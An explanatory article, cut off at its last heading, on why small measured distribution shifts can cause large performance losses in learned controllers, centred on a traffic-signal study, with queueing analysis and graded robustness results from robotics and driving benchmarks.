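# Why small measured distribution shifts can cause large performance losses in learned control, and whether the loss is non-linear in the shift

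## What does it mean to measure a distribution shift for a learned controller?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program acts on a system, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts itself until the scores are high. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers train the controller and those in which they use it. Some difference is nearly always present because simulators simplify, traffic changes with the hour, and tyres wear. A controller can lose much of its performance even when a statistical measure puts this difference close to zero. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) trained a traffic signal controller and found that travel time was 42 to 50% higher under a shift with a measured distance of 0.02,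 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether that is surprising depends on what the 0.02 measures and which travel time is the baseline.

### A traffic signal as a control loop

American traffic engineers sort the traffic through a four-way intersection into eight streams called movements (technically, NEMA phases). The *state* of the intersection is the whole situation at a given second, including the position and speed of each vehicle. The controller receives only part of the state, called the *observation*. In Tonguz and Taschin's simulation of an intersection in Orem, Utah, the observation is the number of incoming vehicles within 30 metres for each movement, the current colour of each light, and the time since it last changed. Thirty metres of lane holds perhaps four or five cars, so a queue of six cars and a queue of forty produce much the same observation.

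Once a second the controller picks an *action*, here one of eight pairs of movements that can have green together. A *reward* follows, a single number, which in this case depends on how many vehicles cross. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action, and it is usually a neural network. Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of rewards over a run, in which later rewards count for less:

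G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and one-second steps, a car that crosses 100 seconds later than another adds 0.37 times as much to the return. The Utah simulation uses DQN, a training method that fits a network to estimate the expected return of each action in each situation. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

The lights change the queues, which in turn change the lights. Control engineers call this a *closed loop*. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, defines a closed loop as systems connected in a cycle, so that each influences the other. A fixed timetable of greens, still common in many cities, is open loop because the queues don't affect it. Feedback can keep a system working when its parameters drift, but it can also cause instability, and it carries sensor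 noise into the system.

### What can shift

Researchers have used "distribution shift" for mismatches in trajectories, in datasets and in the states a policy visits, which are not the same thing. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from the probability of everything that happens in one step:

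p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Each factor can change while the others stay as they were, which gives five sources of shift. For the traffic signal they might look like this:

- Initial state, p(s₀): longer queues are already standing when the controller takes over.
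- Observation mechanism, p(o | s): a radar loses range, so the same queue produces a lower count.
- Policy implementation, p(a | s, o): engineers round the network's numbers to fit a cheap roadside computer (quantization), and the same trained parameters now sometimes yield a different action.
- Transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a): drivers pull away more slowly in the rain. Arrivals also fit here, since the vehicles that turn up in the next second are part of the next state. So does random error added to an action after the policy has issued it.
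- Reward mechanism, p(r | s, a, s′): the city decides that a bus should count for more than a car. A fixed policy behaves exactly as before and simply scores differently.

By this definition, variation is not a shift if the rule that produces it stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step. The scene differs every time, but a shift occurs only if the obstacles start to move by a different rule. Similarly, a queue that grows and empties within the pattern seen in training is not a shift.

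The size of the loss depends on the source of the shift. In benchmark results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse, a simulated running robot (HalfCheetah) earned a return of 5,751 in clean conditions. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the observations cut this to 901, while adding it to the actions cut it to 3,790. Wibowo and colleagues point out that equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances, so we can't conclude that the robot is more than twice as sensitive to observation noise as to action noise.

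### Why the visited states move as well

The five sources do not include the states the controller meets after a run starts, because those states are a consequence that the controller's own actions help to produce.

Suppose that 80 of the 4,000 vehicles in an hour turn left where they used to go straight. The policy gives the left turn as much green time as it did in training, so a few cars fail to clear and the next cycle starts with a longer queue. Such queues were rare in training, so the network's output is less reliable for them, and a poor choice lengthens the queue again. The distribution of arrivals has shifted by 2%, but the distribution of queues may have shifted much more by the end of the hour.

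The best-documented version of this comes from imitation learning, in which a controller learns from recordings of an expert. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to predict braking from whether it was braking a moment ago. This prediction is nearly always right on recorded data, but when the car drives itself, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the input to its next decision, and it keeps braking. The policy alone has shifted the states, with no change in the environment. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that a small error in the action can produce a disproportionately large change in the next state.

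To measure the effect one needs a distribution over visited states. Spencer and colleagues write ρ_π^t for the distribution of states at time t under policy π and average it over a run of T steps:

ρ_π = (1/T) Σₜ ρ_π^t

*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) uses a discounted variant for state-action pairs, d^π = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ dₜ^π. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights sum to one.

### Distances between distributions

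Let p be the shares of traffic on the eight movements in training, and q the shares in deployment. In training, each movement has a share of 0.125. In deployment, 0.02 of the total traffic has moved from one movement to another, so one share has fallen to 0.105, another has risen to 0.145, and the other six are unchanged. The usual measures of distribution shift each give a different value for this change.

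The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences, and total variation (TV) is half of that:

L1 = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = 0.04  
TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = 0.02

TV runs from 0 to 1 and is the smallest possible probability that a draw from p and a draw from q differ, over all ways of pairing the draws (Gibbs and Su, 2002, *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*). Here one could match the vehicles of the two hours so that 98 in 100 take the same movement. Some authors define TV without the factor of one half, so a published value can differ by a factor of two from what the reader expects.

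The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance compares cumulative distribution functions F and G, that is, the probability of a value up to x:

KS = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

The standard KS statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, requires ordered values, and traffic movements have no natural order. Tonguz and Taschin use the name KS for the largest difference in any one share, maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. Both measures equal 0.02 in the example, but they can differ. If movements 1 to 4 each lose 0.02 and movements 5 to 8 each gain 0.02, the largest share difference is still 0.02, but the cumulative gap reaches 0.08. If the movements are then renumbered so that losers and gainers alternate, the cumulative gap falls back to 0.02, even though the traffic is the same.

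KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) ≈ 0.003

KL is asymmetric, although the reverse direction gives nearly the same value here, and it has no upper limit. If roadworks close a left turn that had traffic in training, KL(p‖q) is infinite however few cars used the turn. KL also adds up over independent draws. For an hour's traffic of 4,000 independent vehicles it is about 13, so 0.003 per vehicle and 13 per hour describe the same change.

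The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far probability has to travel. It is the lowest average distance d(X, Y) over all ways of pairing draws X from p with draws Y from q:

W(p, q) = min E[d(X, Y)], which on a line equals ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

W depends on how the analyst defines d. If any two movements count as 1 apart, W is 0.02, the same as TV. If the movements sit on a line at unit spacing and the traffic went from movement 1 to movement 8, W is 0.14. W is better suited to quantities that have units, such as queue length in cars.

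Control studies often report shift as the change in a physical parameter θ, either as |θ_use − θ_train| or as a fraction of θ_train, without using probability. A drop in tyre friction from 0.8 to 0.6 is a shift of 0.2, or 25%. This number is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure how different the resulting motion will be.

Gibbs and Su show that the choice of measure can change the rate and nature of convergence between distributions. That choice can also change the shape of a plot of loss against shift, because the measure is the plot's horizontal axis.

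### Inputs, dynamics or visited states

Each of these formulas compares two distributions. The traffic shares are an input to the control loop that the signal does not affect. An engineer can compare these shares before deployment, without running the controller. The monitoring system that supplied the Utah data already records vehicle counts per movement in intervals of 5, 15 and 60 minutes.

Comparing only what the controller observes can miss a shift altogether. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case with two positions, left and right. Before the shift, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7. After the shift, it starts there with probability 0.3, but its camera is mirrored, so it still observes "left" with probability 0.7. Any distance between the distributions of first observations before and after the shift is therefore zero.

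Measures of shift in the *dynamics* compare the distributions of the next state under the old and new conditions, given the same state and action, and then take an average or a maximum over states and actions. Making this comparison before deployment requires either a model of the new conditions or trials in them, though a single parameter such as friction may be measurable on site. The size of the shift depends heavily on the formula. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two uniform distributions of equal width that do not overlap. KL is infinite and TV is 1 however wide the gap between them, while the Wasserstein distance equals the distance between their centres. Similarly, if a car in a simulator without randomness used to roll 10 metres in a second and now rolls 9.9, the shift is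 1 in TV, the maximum, but 0.1 metres in Wasserstein distance.

*Visited states* are the hardest to compare in advance, because their new distribution doesn't exist until the policy has run under the new conditions, and the comparison was meant to predict the outcome of that run. Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem and get around it with a high-fidelity simulator. For a shift in the environment, the simulator would have to include the shift.

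Comparing the visited states is worth the effort, though, because it can bound the loss in performance. If the cost of each step depends only on the state and lies between 0 and 1, the average cost cannot change by more than the TV distance between the two distributions of visited states. A small distance between inputs gives no such guarantee, because inputs affect the states through the control loop.

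### Performance drop and regret

The *degradation curve* plots a fixed controller's performance against a shift measure δ. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) compares runs of a pretrained agent with and without the shift, using the same random seeds so that the two runs are identical until the shift begins. If the controller keeps learning, as in the grid-world experiments of Wibowo and colleagues, later scores reflect both the loss caused by the shift and the controller's recovery from it.

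Write J(π, δ) for the performance of policy π at shift δ. Two losses go by similar names:

performance drop = J(π, 0) − J(π, δ)  
regret = J(π*, δ) − J(π, δ)

In the second line, π* is the best policy for the shifted conditions, or in practice one retrained in them. Suppose vehicles take 75 seconds on average in the training hour and 110 seconds after the traffic changes, and a controller retrained on the new traffic brings the average down to 100. The drop is 35 seconds and the regret is 10. Retraining does not remove the other 25 seconds, presumably because the new traffic is harder. Regret can also exceed the drop. If traffic thins out, the old controller may do as well as before, so there is no drop, while a retrained one would do much better.

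Many studies report the drop in performance as a percentage of the training score, so it depends on how good the controller was to begin with. In results collected by Wibowo and colleagues for a driving simulator with changed road layouts, the return of one learning method, DrQ, fell 58%, from 38 to 16, and that of another, SRM, fell 86%, from 92 to 13. Their final returns were similar, so the percentages differ mainly because SRM started higher.

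A curve of loss against shift shows two separate things, whether the loss is large for the measured shift and whether the loss per unit of shift changes as the shift grows. If the loss is 30 seconds at a shift of 0.02 and 60 seconds at 0.04, the curve is steep and straight. If the losses are instead 2 and 60 seconds, the curve bends, and a test at 0.02 would not have revealed the large loss at 0.04.

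## How did a shift of 0.02 come to add about half to travel time at a traffic signal?

Tonguz and Taschin trained their agent on a single hour of traffic, from 7 to 8 am on Tuesday 14 March 2023, when 3,978 vehicles came through the intersection in Orem. They made ten versions of this hour by shuffling the departure times, but every version had the same number of vehicles on each movement. The agent therefore learned to handle one mix of traffic at one volume. They then tested it on other mixes and volumes without further training.

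Tonguz and Taschin used two measures of performance. Normalized throughput is the share of the hour's scheduled vehicles that cross the intersection before the hour ends. Extended travel time runs from the moment a vehicle is due to depart until it arrives, so it includes any wait to enter a road that is already full. When traffic backs up, this wait can be a large part of the total. They also plot the delay on the approaches alone, and those values are much lower.

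### The three experiments

The first experiment used three other hours from the same day. Travel time rose from 74 seconds in the training hour to 635 seconds at 5–6 pm. Real hours can differ in both the mix of movements and the number of vehicles, so the second experiment varied one at a time. Throughput fell and travel time rose as the mix moved further from the training mix, with volume held at its training level. When the mix stayed the same and the volume ranged from 2,000 to 7,000 vehicles, performance was best near 4,000 and got worse above and below that.

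Congestion can't explain why the agent did worse below 4,000 vehicles, because fewer vehicles should mean shorter queues under any reasonable controller. The likely cause is the policy itself, because its training didn't include traffic this light.

The third experiment tested 91 scenarios, combining seven mixes with thirteen volumes from 4,000 to 7,000 vehicles in steps of 250. The headline figures are averages from this experiment. Each additional 0.02 of KS distance (the largest change in any one movement's share) added 42% to travel time and cut throughput by 3.7%. Each additional 500 vehicles added 76% to travel time and cut throughput by 4.3%. The abstract gives "about 50%" for the same 0.02, which may be rounded up or may be the value at one volume.

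Every volume in this experiment is above the training volume, and the middle one, 5,500, is 38% above it. The 42% is thus mostly the effect of a changed mix at an intersection that already has more traffic than the agent trained on.

### Separating the mix from the volume

The table below gives the results for the four real hours. Its last column shows the travel time that would result if the KS distance were the only cause and each 0.02 of distance multiplied travel time by 1.42.

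| Hour | KS distance | Normalized throughput | Travel time (s) | Travel time from KS alone (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am (training) | 0 | 0.98 | 74 | 74 |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 0.89 | 221 | 130 |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 0.70 | 315 | 240 |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 0.66 | 635 | 249 |

Between 2–3 pm and 5–6 pm the KS distance hardly changes, yet travel time doubles, so something else must have changed, most likely the number of vehicles. Tonguz and Taschin don't give the volumes for the three test hours, but they warn that these differ. They find that travel time rises by an average of 76% with each additional 500 vehicles. At that rate, about 830 more vehicles than in the training hour would account for the gap between 249 and 635 seconds. That increase of a fifth is plausible for an evening peak.

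Tonguz and Taschin describe the relation between KS distance and performance as linear. This is fair for throughput, because a loss of 3.7% per step gives nearly the same total whether the steps are added or compounded. For travel time, two steps that each add 42% of the starting value give a factor of 1.84, while two steps that each multiply travel time by 1.42 give 2.02. Tonguz and Taschin write that travel time roughly doubles at a KS distance of 0.04, the point at which they suggest a transport department could take the agent out of service. Compounding fits that figure better, and would make the loss exponential, but "roughly" is too imprecise to settle whether the relation is linear or exponential.

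The reported distances are also inconsistent. The KS distance goes up to 1.0 in the description of the second experiment and up to 0.6, in steps of 0.1, in that of the third, but the appendix gives a range ending at 0.12 for both. If the seven mixes in the third experiment were 0.1 apart, the shift of 0.02 might be 0.1, and the loss would be a fifth as steep. The smaller range is probably correct, because it fits the L1 distances in the appendix. Any share that one movement gains must come from the others, so L1 is always at least twice the KS distance as Tonguz and Taschin define it. Their largest L1 value is about 0.24, which rules out any KS distance above 0.12. Seven mixes between 0 and 0.12 are also exactly 0.02 apart, as the averages require.

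### Why delay climbs steeply near capacity

The simplest model of a queue already has a very steep loss curve. Suppose vehicles arrive at random at an average rate λ and leave at an average rate μ, the capacity, with random service times (strictly, exponentially distributed ones). The load is ρ = λ/μ. In the long run, the probability that n vehicles are in the queue is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, so the mean number is ρ/(1 − ρ). Dividing this by the arrival rate gives the mean time that a vehicle spends in the queue, including its own service:

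T = 1/(μ − λ)

T rises by 11% when the load goes from 0.50 to 0.55, but it doubles when the load goes from 0.90 to 0.95. A real signal releases vehicles in bursts, so the exact numbers differ, but delay still climbs steeply as an intersection approaches capacity.

A shift in the traffic mix can push one movement towards capacity while the total volume stays the same. Suppose eight movements carry equal traffic, each with its own queue at a load of 0.83. Then 0.02 of the total traffic switches from one movement to another, while the green times stay the same. The busier movement's share rises from 0.125 to 0.145, which is 16% more traffic, and its load rises to 0.96. Its vehicles take 4.6 times as long as before, and the average time for all vehicles at the intersection rises by 47%. If the initial load is 0.60, the same shift adds only 2.5% to the average time.

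The example is cruder than the Orem simulation, in which the agent does respond to the queue within its 30 metres of detection. But it gives an ordinary explanation for how a distance of 0.02 could add about half to travel time. The explanation requires only a busy intersection and a controller that doesn't move enough green time to where the traffic went.

An engineer could undo this loss by reallocating green time to match the new traffic mix, which would return every load to 0.83 and remove the additional 47%. If the mix instead stays the same and all traffic grows by 10%, the load rises to 0.91, travel time nearly doubles, and no reallocation of green time helps. The performance drop is large in both cases, but only the changed mix leaves regret, meaning a gap that a better controller could close.

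The formula no longer applies above capacity, because the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. If demand exceeds capacity by 10% for an hour, the average wait is three minutes. In Orem, a third of the vehicles scheduled for 5–6 pm had not crossed by the end of the hour, so at least some movements must have received more traffic than the agent let through. A better policy might have let more through, or the intersection might have been at capacity.

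### Comparison with a retrained agent

Telling these possibilities apart requires testing a second controller on the same traffic, either an agent retrained on that traffic or a good rule-based controller. Tonguz and Taschin tested neither, so their figures measure the drop in performance, and the regret is unknown.

Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, did include a retrained agent. They studied MetaLight, which trains a network on many traffic scenarios so that a few more training steps can fit it to a new one. Adapting it took about two minutes, while training an agent from scratch took two hours. They used 25 training scenarios, built from five base mixes, and five test scenarios. Three test scenarios had mixes further from the training data, and two had more familiar mixes with about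 30% more vehicles. They also trained an agent on one scenario and ran it on the others without adapting it.

It isn't clear which scenario the unadapted agent trained on. According to the text, it was scenario 1, but there the agent is 7% slower than the one trained for that scenario. Its best result is in scenario 2, where it even beats the agent trained from scratch for that scenario. The text also puts its losses on "the other four scenarios" at 7 to 66%, and the four scenarios with a loss are 1, 3, 4 and 5, so it more likely trained on scenario 2. The vehicle counts are also ambiguous, because they belong to the training mixes according to the caption and to the test scenarios according to the text. Two of the five have about 30% more traffic, which matches the test scenarios. The table below follows these readings, with share differences calculated from the published counts.

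| Test scenario | Vehicles per hour | Largest share difference from scenario 2 | MetaLight (s) | Retrained agent (s) | Unadapted agent (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,310 | 0.19 | 97 | 79 | 85 |
| 2 | 1,340 | 0 | 96 | 85 | 83 |
| 3 | 1,310 | 0.18 | 101 | 96 | 106 |
| 4 | 1,760 | 0.02 | 116 | 110 | 124 |
| 5 | 1,690 | 0.19 | 153 | 147 | 245 |

In scenario 4, the unadapted agent faces nearly the same traffic mix it trained on, with no share differing by more than 0.02, but 31% more vehicles. Travel time rises 49%, from 83 seconds to 124. This is almost exactly the headline result from Orem, and here the main cause is the higher volume. Travel time is still 110 seconds with an agent trained for scenario 4, so retraining recovers only 14 of the 41 additional seconds.

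In scenario 3, the volume is almost the same as in scenario 2, but the largest share difference is 0.18, nine times the Orem figure. Travel time rises by only 28%, to 106 seconds, and the agent is 10% slower than a retrained one. This intersection carried about a third as many vehicles per hour as the one in the Orem study and may have had spare capacity. The agents also differ, so load may not fully explain the smaller increase.

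When the mix and the volume both change, as in scenario 5, travel time is 245 seconds with the unadapted agent and 147 with the retrained one. That is a loss of 66%, compared with 10% when only the mix changes and 12% when only the volume changes. Taschin and colleagues measure shift by the KL divergence between traffic shares, which, like any distance between shares, does not account for the additional vehicles. By this measure, scenario 5 is about as far from the training mix as scenario 3, where only the mix changes, although its loss is six times larger.

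MetaLight's travel time was within about 5% of the retrained agent's in scenarios 3 to 5, but 12% longer in scenario 2 and 22% longer in scenario 1. Its performance is roughly flat up to a KL divergence of 0.12 from the average training mix and then worsens, with scenario 1 at 0.209. This suggests a threshold, but the pattern rests on only five points. The ranking of scenarios also depends on the measure, since scenario 5 has MetaLight's longest travel time but its smallest loss relative to retraining.

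A retrained agent is also an imperfect baseline. In a further test with real traffic counts, the unadapted agent took 71 seconds in one scenario and the retrained agent took 82, so retraining can produce a worse policy than the one it replaces. I would therefore not read much into differences of 10% in this study, though a difference of 66% is hard to explain by luck in training.

### Comparison with rule-based controllers

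A rule-based controller helps to show how much harder the traffic itself has become. In *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, Taschin and Tonguz (2025) generated 20 scenarios with different traffic mixes and exactly 4,000 vehicles each. They trained a learned controller for each scenario and tested it on all 20, then did the same with an actuated controller, the standard type that extends or ends a green phase according to detectors in the road. Travel time rose with the distance between scenarios for both controllers, though the relation was stronger for the learned one. A change in the mix can therefore increase travel time even when the number of vehicles stays the same, including under a conventional controller.

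But these results provide little evidence about small shifts. Taschin and Tonguz measure distance by counting the five-minute intervals in which traffic on a movement differs by more than a standard engineering threshold. Moving 0.02 of 4,000 vehicles to another movement adds about seven vehicles to a typical count of around 30 per interval. That is well under the threshold, so a shift like the one in Orem would have a distance of zero. The runs include a controller trained for each scenario, so regret could be calculated from them, but the paper plots only travel time and throughput.

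*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) compares learned controllers, including versions trained with incidents, with a rule-based controller on the same simulated grid of 16 intersections. Under MPLight, a learned controller, travel time averaged 159 seconds in normal traffic and 192 with incidents. Under max-pressure, a rule that favours movements with long queues and room downstream, it rose from 161 to 194 seconds. The increase was 33 seconds in both cases, so it is not evidence of a weakness specific to the learned controller. A version of MPLight trained with incidents averaged 179 seconds, which suggests that some of the loss was avoidable, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 46 seconds for the 192-second average. Under IDQN, another learned controller, travel time rose from 152 to 235 seconds, and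 training it with incidents did not help.

### Other tests with graded demand

Some studies, such as *SelectLight* (2026), retrain the controller at every demand level. This measures how difficult each level is for a controller trained on it, but not how a fixed controller would perform. The studies that keep the controller fixed mostly find much smaller losses than the one in Orem.

Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained an agent on traffic counts from Kuwait and changed all volumes by 15%. The average delay in seconds was:

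| Controller | 15% less traffic | Training volume | 15% more traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26.3 | 27.2 | 29.4 |
| Actuated | 35.8 | 41.5 | 46.8 |
| Fixed-time | 43.3 | 50.7 | 52.1 |

The learned controller's delay rises by 0.9 seconds over the first step and 2.2 over the second, so the curve bends gently upwards. With 15% more traffic, its performance worsens by 8%, whereas at the average rate in Orem the same increase would nearly double travel time. One reason may be that each training run covered a whole day, from empty night hours to the evening peak, so the agent practised on a wide range of volumes. Alsaqabi also chose the 15% to keep the intersection within a serviceable range, and an average over 24 hours includes many hours with little traffic. Delay is also a narrower measure than travel time, because it counts only time at a standstill.

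*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a fixed learned controller on a simulated corridor near capacity, at 10% below and 5% above the measured volume. Travel time rises with volume under both the learned and the actuated controller, and the learned one performs better throughout. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) tests volumes much further from the training volume. Its controller, which clears the way for emergency vehicles, was trained at 0.10 vehicles per second at each entry to the network. At volumes from half to three times that level, its advantage over a fixed-time method stayed between 37 and 39%. Travel times could have grown much longer under both methods while that advantage held, so the result does not show the shape of the degradation curve.

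A change in traffic mix appears to be harder for a fixed controller than a moderate change in volume. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained an agent on one pattern of origins and destinations and compared it with actuated control that they had optimized for each test pattern. They measured how much each test pattern differed from the training pattern on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.216, the learned controller had less delay than actuated control on most movements. At 0.603, it had more delay on the eastbound left turn and through movements, two of the busier ones. A second agent, trained on three patterns, still beat actuated control on most movements at 0.603, and the broader training had almost no effect on its performance on the original pattern.

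Kwesiga and colleagues kept demand between 0.5 and 1.05 times capacity. They explain that well above capacity, most green phases run to their maximum length, so learned and actuated controllers both behave like a fixed timetable. This may not hold for every design. In *LightSim* (2026), which introduces a traffic simulator, a DQN controller's lead over fixed-time and max-pressure control grows as demand rises from 0.7 to 1.3 times capacity. The large gap between the unadapted and retrained agents in scenario 5 of the MetaLight study also appeared in heavy traffic.

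Training can also target the mixes that a controller handles worst. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, estimated the worst-case combinations of demand patterns for a nine-intersection grid modelled on central Athens, then continued training their existing agents on those combinations without changing the controller's design. Queues became up to 51% shorter. Both versions were tested on the same roads with the same traffic, so the difference must have come from the policy.

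## Do other learned controllers fail suddenly or gradually as the shift grows?

Researchers have found both sudden and gradual failure outside traffic control, sometimes in the same controller. A small robot boat used more and more power as one of its thrusters weakened, but it reached almost the same share of its targets. A simulated running robot lost 84% of its return at the lowest level of sensor noise tested.

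Many studies test only one size of shift, so they can't show whether performance falls suddenly or gradually. To show this, a study must test a fixed controller on at least three sizes of the same shift, including zero. Results from studies that do this fall into four rough groups: a plateau followed by a fall, a steady decline, a steep initial drop that levels off, and occasionally an improvement.

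### A robot boat with a weakening thruster

The most complete graded test comes from Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*. Their vessel is a 1.35-metre catamaran that collects floating bottles by driving over them. Its policy, a small network that sets the power of two thrusters, one on each hull, was trained in simulation with a reinforcement learning method called PPO (proximal policy optimization). They sent the vessel to the same 15 targets under 14 conditions, both in a second simulator and on real water. An approach succeeds if the centre of the vessel comes within 0.15 metres of the target on the first pass.

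In one series, they weakened the right thruster in steps. Energy in the table below is the sum of the thruster commands per metre of distance to the target. The last column is calculated and does not come from the study.

| Loss of right thruster | Targets reached, field | Final distance (m), field | Energy, simulation | Energy, field | Energy if the vessel only makes up the lost thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
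| 0 | 15 of 15 | 0.04 | 32.5 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| 10% | 15 of 15 | 0.04 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 34.7 |
| 30% | 15 of 15 | 0.05 | 40.6 | 40.2 | 39.9 |
| 50% | 14 of 15 | 0.08 | 52.2 | 53.1 | 49.3 |

The number of targets reached stays flat and then drops by one. Energy use on the water rises by 6%, 22% and 61%, so its curve bends upwards. Most of this bend is arithmetic. A thruster that delivers half of each command needs twice the command for the same push, and one that has lost a fraction α needs 1/(1 − α) times the command. If the two thrusters normally share the work equally, total effort grows by a factor of

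½ (1 + 1/(1 − α))

This factor gives the last column, and the measurements follow it closely up to a 30% loss of thrust. The controller still compensates for the lost thrust, but the curve is non-linear because the effort required grows faster than the loss.

The paper's results label the middle level 20%, but its description of the tests gives 30%. The formula also indicates that 30% is correct, because a 20% loss would add only about 12% to the effort, and the vessel used 22% more.

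Batista and colleagues varied thruster strength by at most 10% during training, so the policy had no practice with losses of 30 or 50%. Its performance did not drop suddenly at the edge of the training range. It missed only once, at a 50% loss, because the weakened thruster could not turn it sharply enough. To turn sharply clockwise, the right thruster must push backwards, and at half strength it could produce only 1 newton. The policy held the command at its limit, missed, turned round and reached the target on a later pass. A greater loss would presumably cause many more misses, because no policy can command more than full power, but the tests stopped at 50%.

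They also moved the target's apparent position in the camera image by up to 5, 25 and 50 pixels. At every level, the vessel reached every target and finished about 4 centimetres away. Only a secondary measure, unnecessary turning, gradually worsened, from 0.18 radians to 0.20, 0.29 and 0.36. Noise of 50 pixels is about ten times what the real camera produces, so this fixed controller kept reaching its targets well beyond the normal range of noise.

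A third series added an off-centre load. On the water, energy use rose from 32.9 to 41.0 when a 5.2 kg load was placed 10 centimetres off centre, then to 42.1 when the same load was moved to 20 centimetres. In simulation, where drag also increased in two equal steps, energy use rose more evenly, from 32.5 to 35.6 and then 39.1. Both sets of tests label the shifts "moderate" and "strong", but the pattern of increase differs largely because the steps themselves differ.

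Combining the shifts can increase energy by more than the sum of their separate effects. With a 30% thruster loss, the strongly off-centre load and 50 pixels of noise, the measured increase on the water was 22, compared with a sum of 17 for the separate shifts. In simulation, the measured increase was 25, compared with a sum of 15. For the milder combination, the measured increase and the sum were nearly equal. The vessel still reached all 15 targets. Traffic mix and volume interacted in a similar way in the MetaLight study, where the loss was much larger when both changed.

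The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from one policy. Batista and colleagues trained policies with five random seeds and found that they behaved similarly, but tested only one on the water.

### Steep first steps

The running robot, HalfCheetah, gives a very different picture. Its returns at a noise level of 0.10 appeared earlier, and Wibowo and colleagues also give those at 0.15. The results come from Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark in which researchers add disturbances to a trained policy's observations or actions. The policy learned with PPO and without noise:

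| Standard deviation of noise | Return, noise on observations | Return, noise on actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3,790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

With noise on the observations, the robot's return falls by 485 points per 0.01 of noise up to 0.10, and by 57 points per 0.01 after that. With noise on the actions, the two rates are 196 and 144, which is close to a steady decline.

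The curve for observation noise probably flattens because there is little return left to lose. A robot that has lost 84% of its return can lose only another 16 percentage points, unless it runs backwards and its return becomes negative. Because the test starts at a noise level of 0.10, it is also unclear where the steep part of the curve lies. Return might fall from the first trace of noise, or it might hold up to 0.05 and collapse between there and 0.10. Engineers would most want to distinguish these two cases.

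Wibowo and colleagues also collect results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark for policies that work from camera images. Some of its policies fail at the first level of visual change. VRL3, a learning method tested on tasks for a simulated robot hand, had a success rate of about 90% in its training scene, but zero after either an "easy" or a "hard" change of colours and textures. On robosuite, a set of simulated robot arm tasks, the return of DrQ-v2 fell from about 461 to 48 at the easy level, then stayed at 52 and 45 at the two harder ones. Performance is nearly flat across the three shifted levels, but Wibowo and colleagues warn against reading this kind of flatness as robustness, since the performance is poor throughout.

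### The same shift with different learners

RL-ViGen also shows how much the shape depends on the learning method. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the benchmark's authors trained policies under one kind of weather and lighting and then tested them, without further training, under three increasingly different kinds. The five methods below all had a return of about 90 in training:

| Method | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Shape |
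|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 90 | 98 | 65 | 22 | Slight gain, then a fall |
| SRM | 92 | 90 | 63 | 45 | Plateau, then a fall |
| PIE-G | 90 | 57 | 58 | 22 | Drop, plateau, second drop |
| DrQ-v2 | 90 | 38 | 9 | 3 | Steep first step |
| CURL | 87 | 34 | 5 | 1 | Steep first step |

The levels have an order but no defined distances between them, so the shape of any single row depends on where one places "easy" and "medium" on the horizontal axis, but the differences between rows do not depend on that choice. By the easy level, SRM has lost 2 of the 47 points it loses in total, while CURL has lost 53 of 86. No position for "easy" makes both curves straight, so at least some of the shape must come from the policies. A later section on the weaknesses of learned policies covers why some training methods give a wider plateau.

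The training scores are less certain than the others because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published learning curves and averaged the last tenth of training. SVEA's apparent gain of 8 points under easy weather could therefore be an error in the baseline.

Even for a single method, the way loss grows can depend on the type of shift. PIE-G's success rate on the robot hand tasks was about 86% in training. Under changed colours, it fell to 65% at the easy level and 60% at the harder one, so most of the loss came at the easy level. Under a changed camera position, it fell to 71% and then to 16%, so most of the loss came at the harder level. Testing only the easy level would therefore have made the camera change look less harmful than the colour change.

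### Controllers that keep learning

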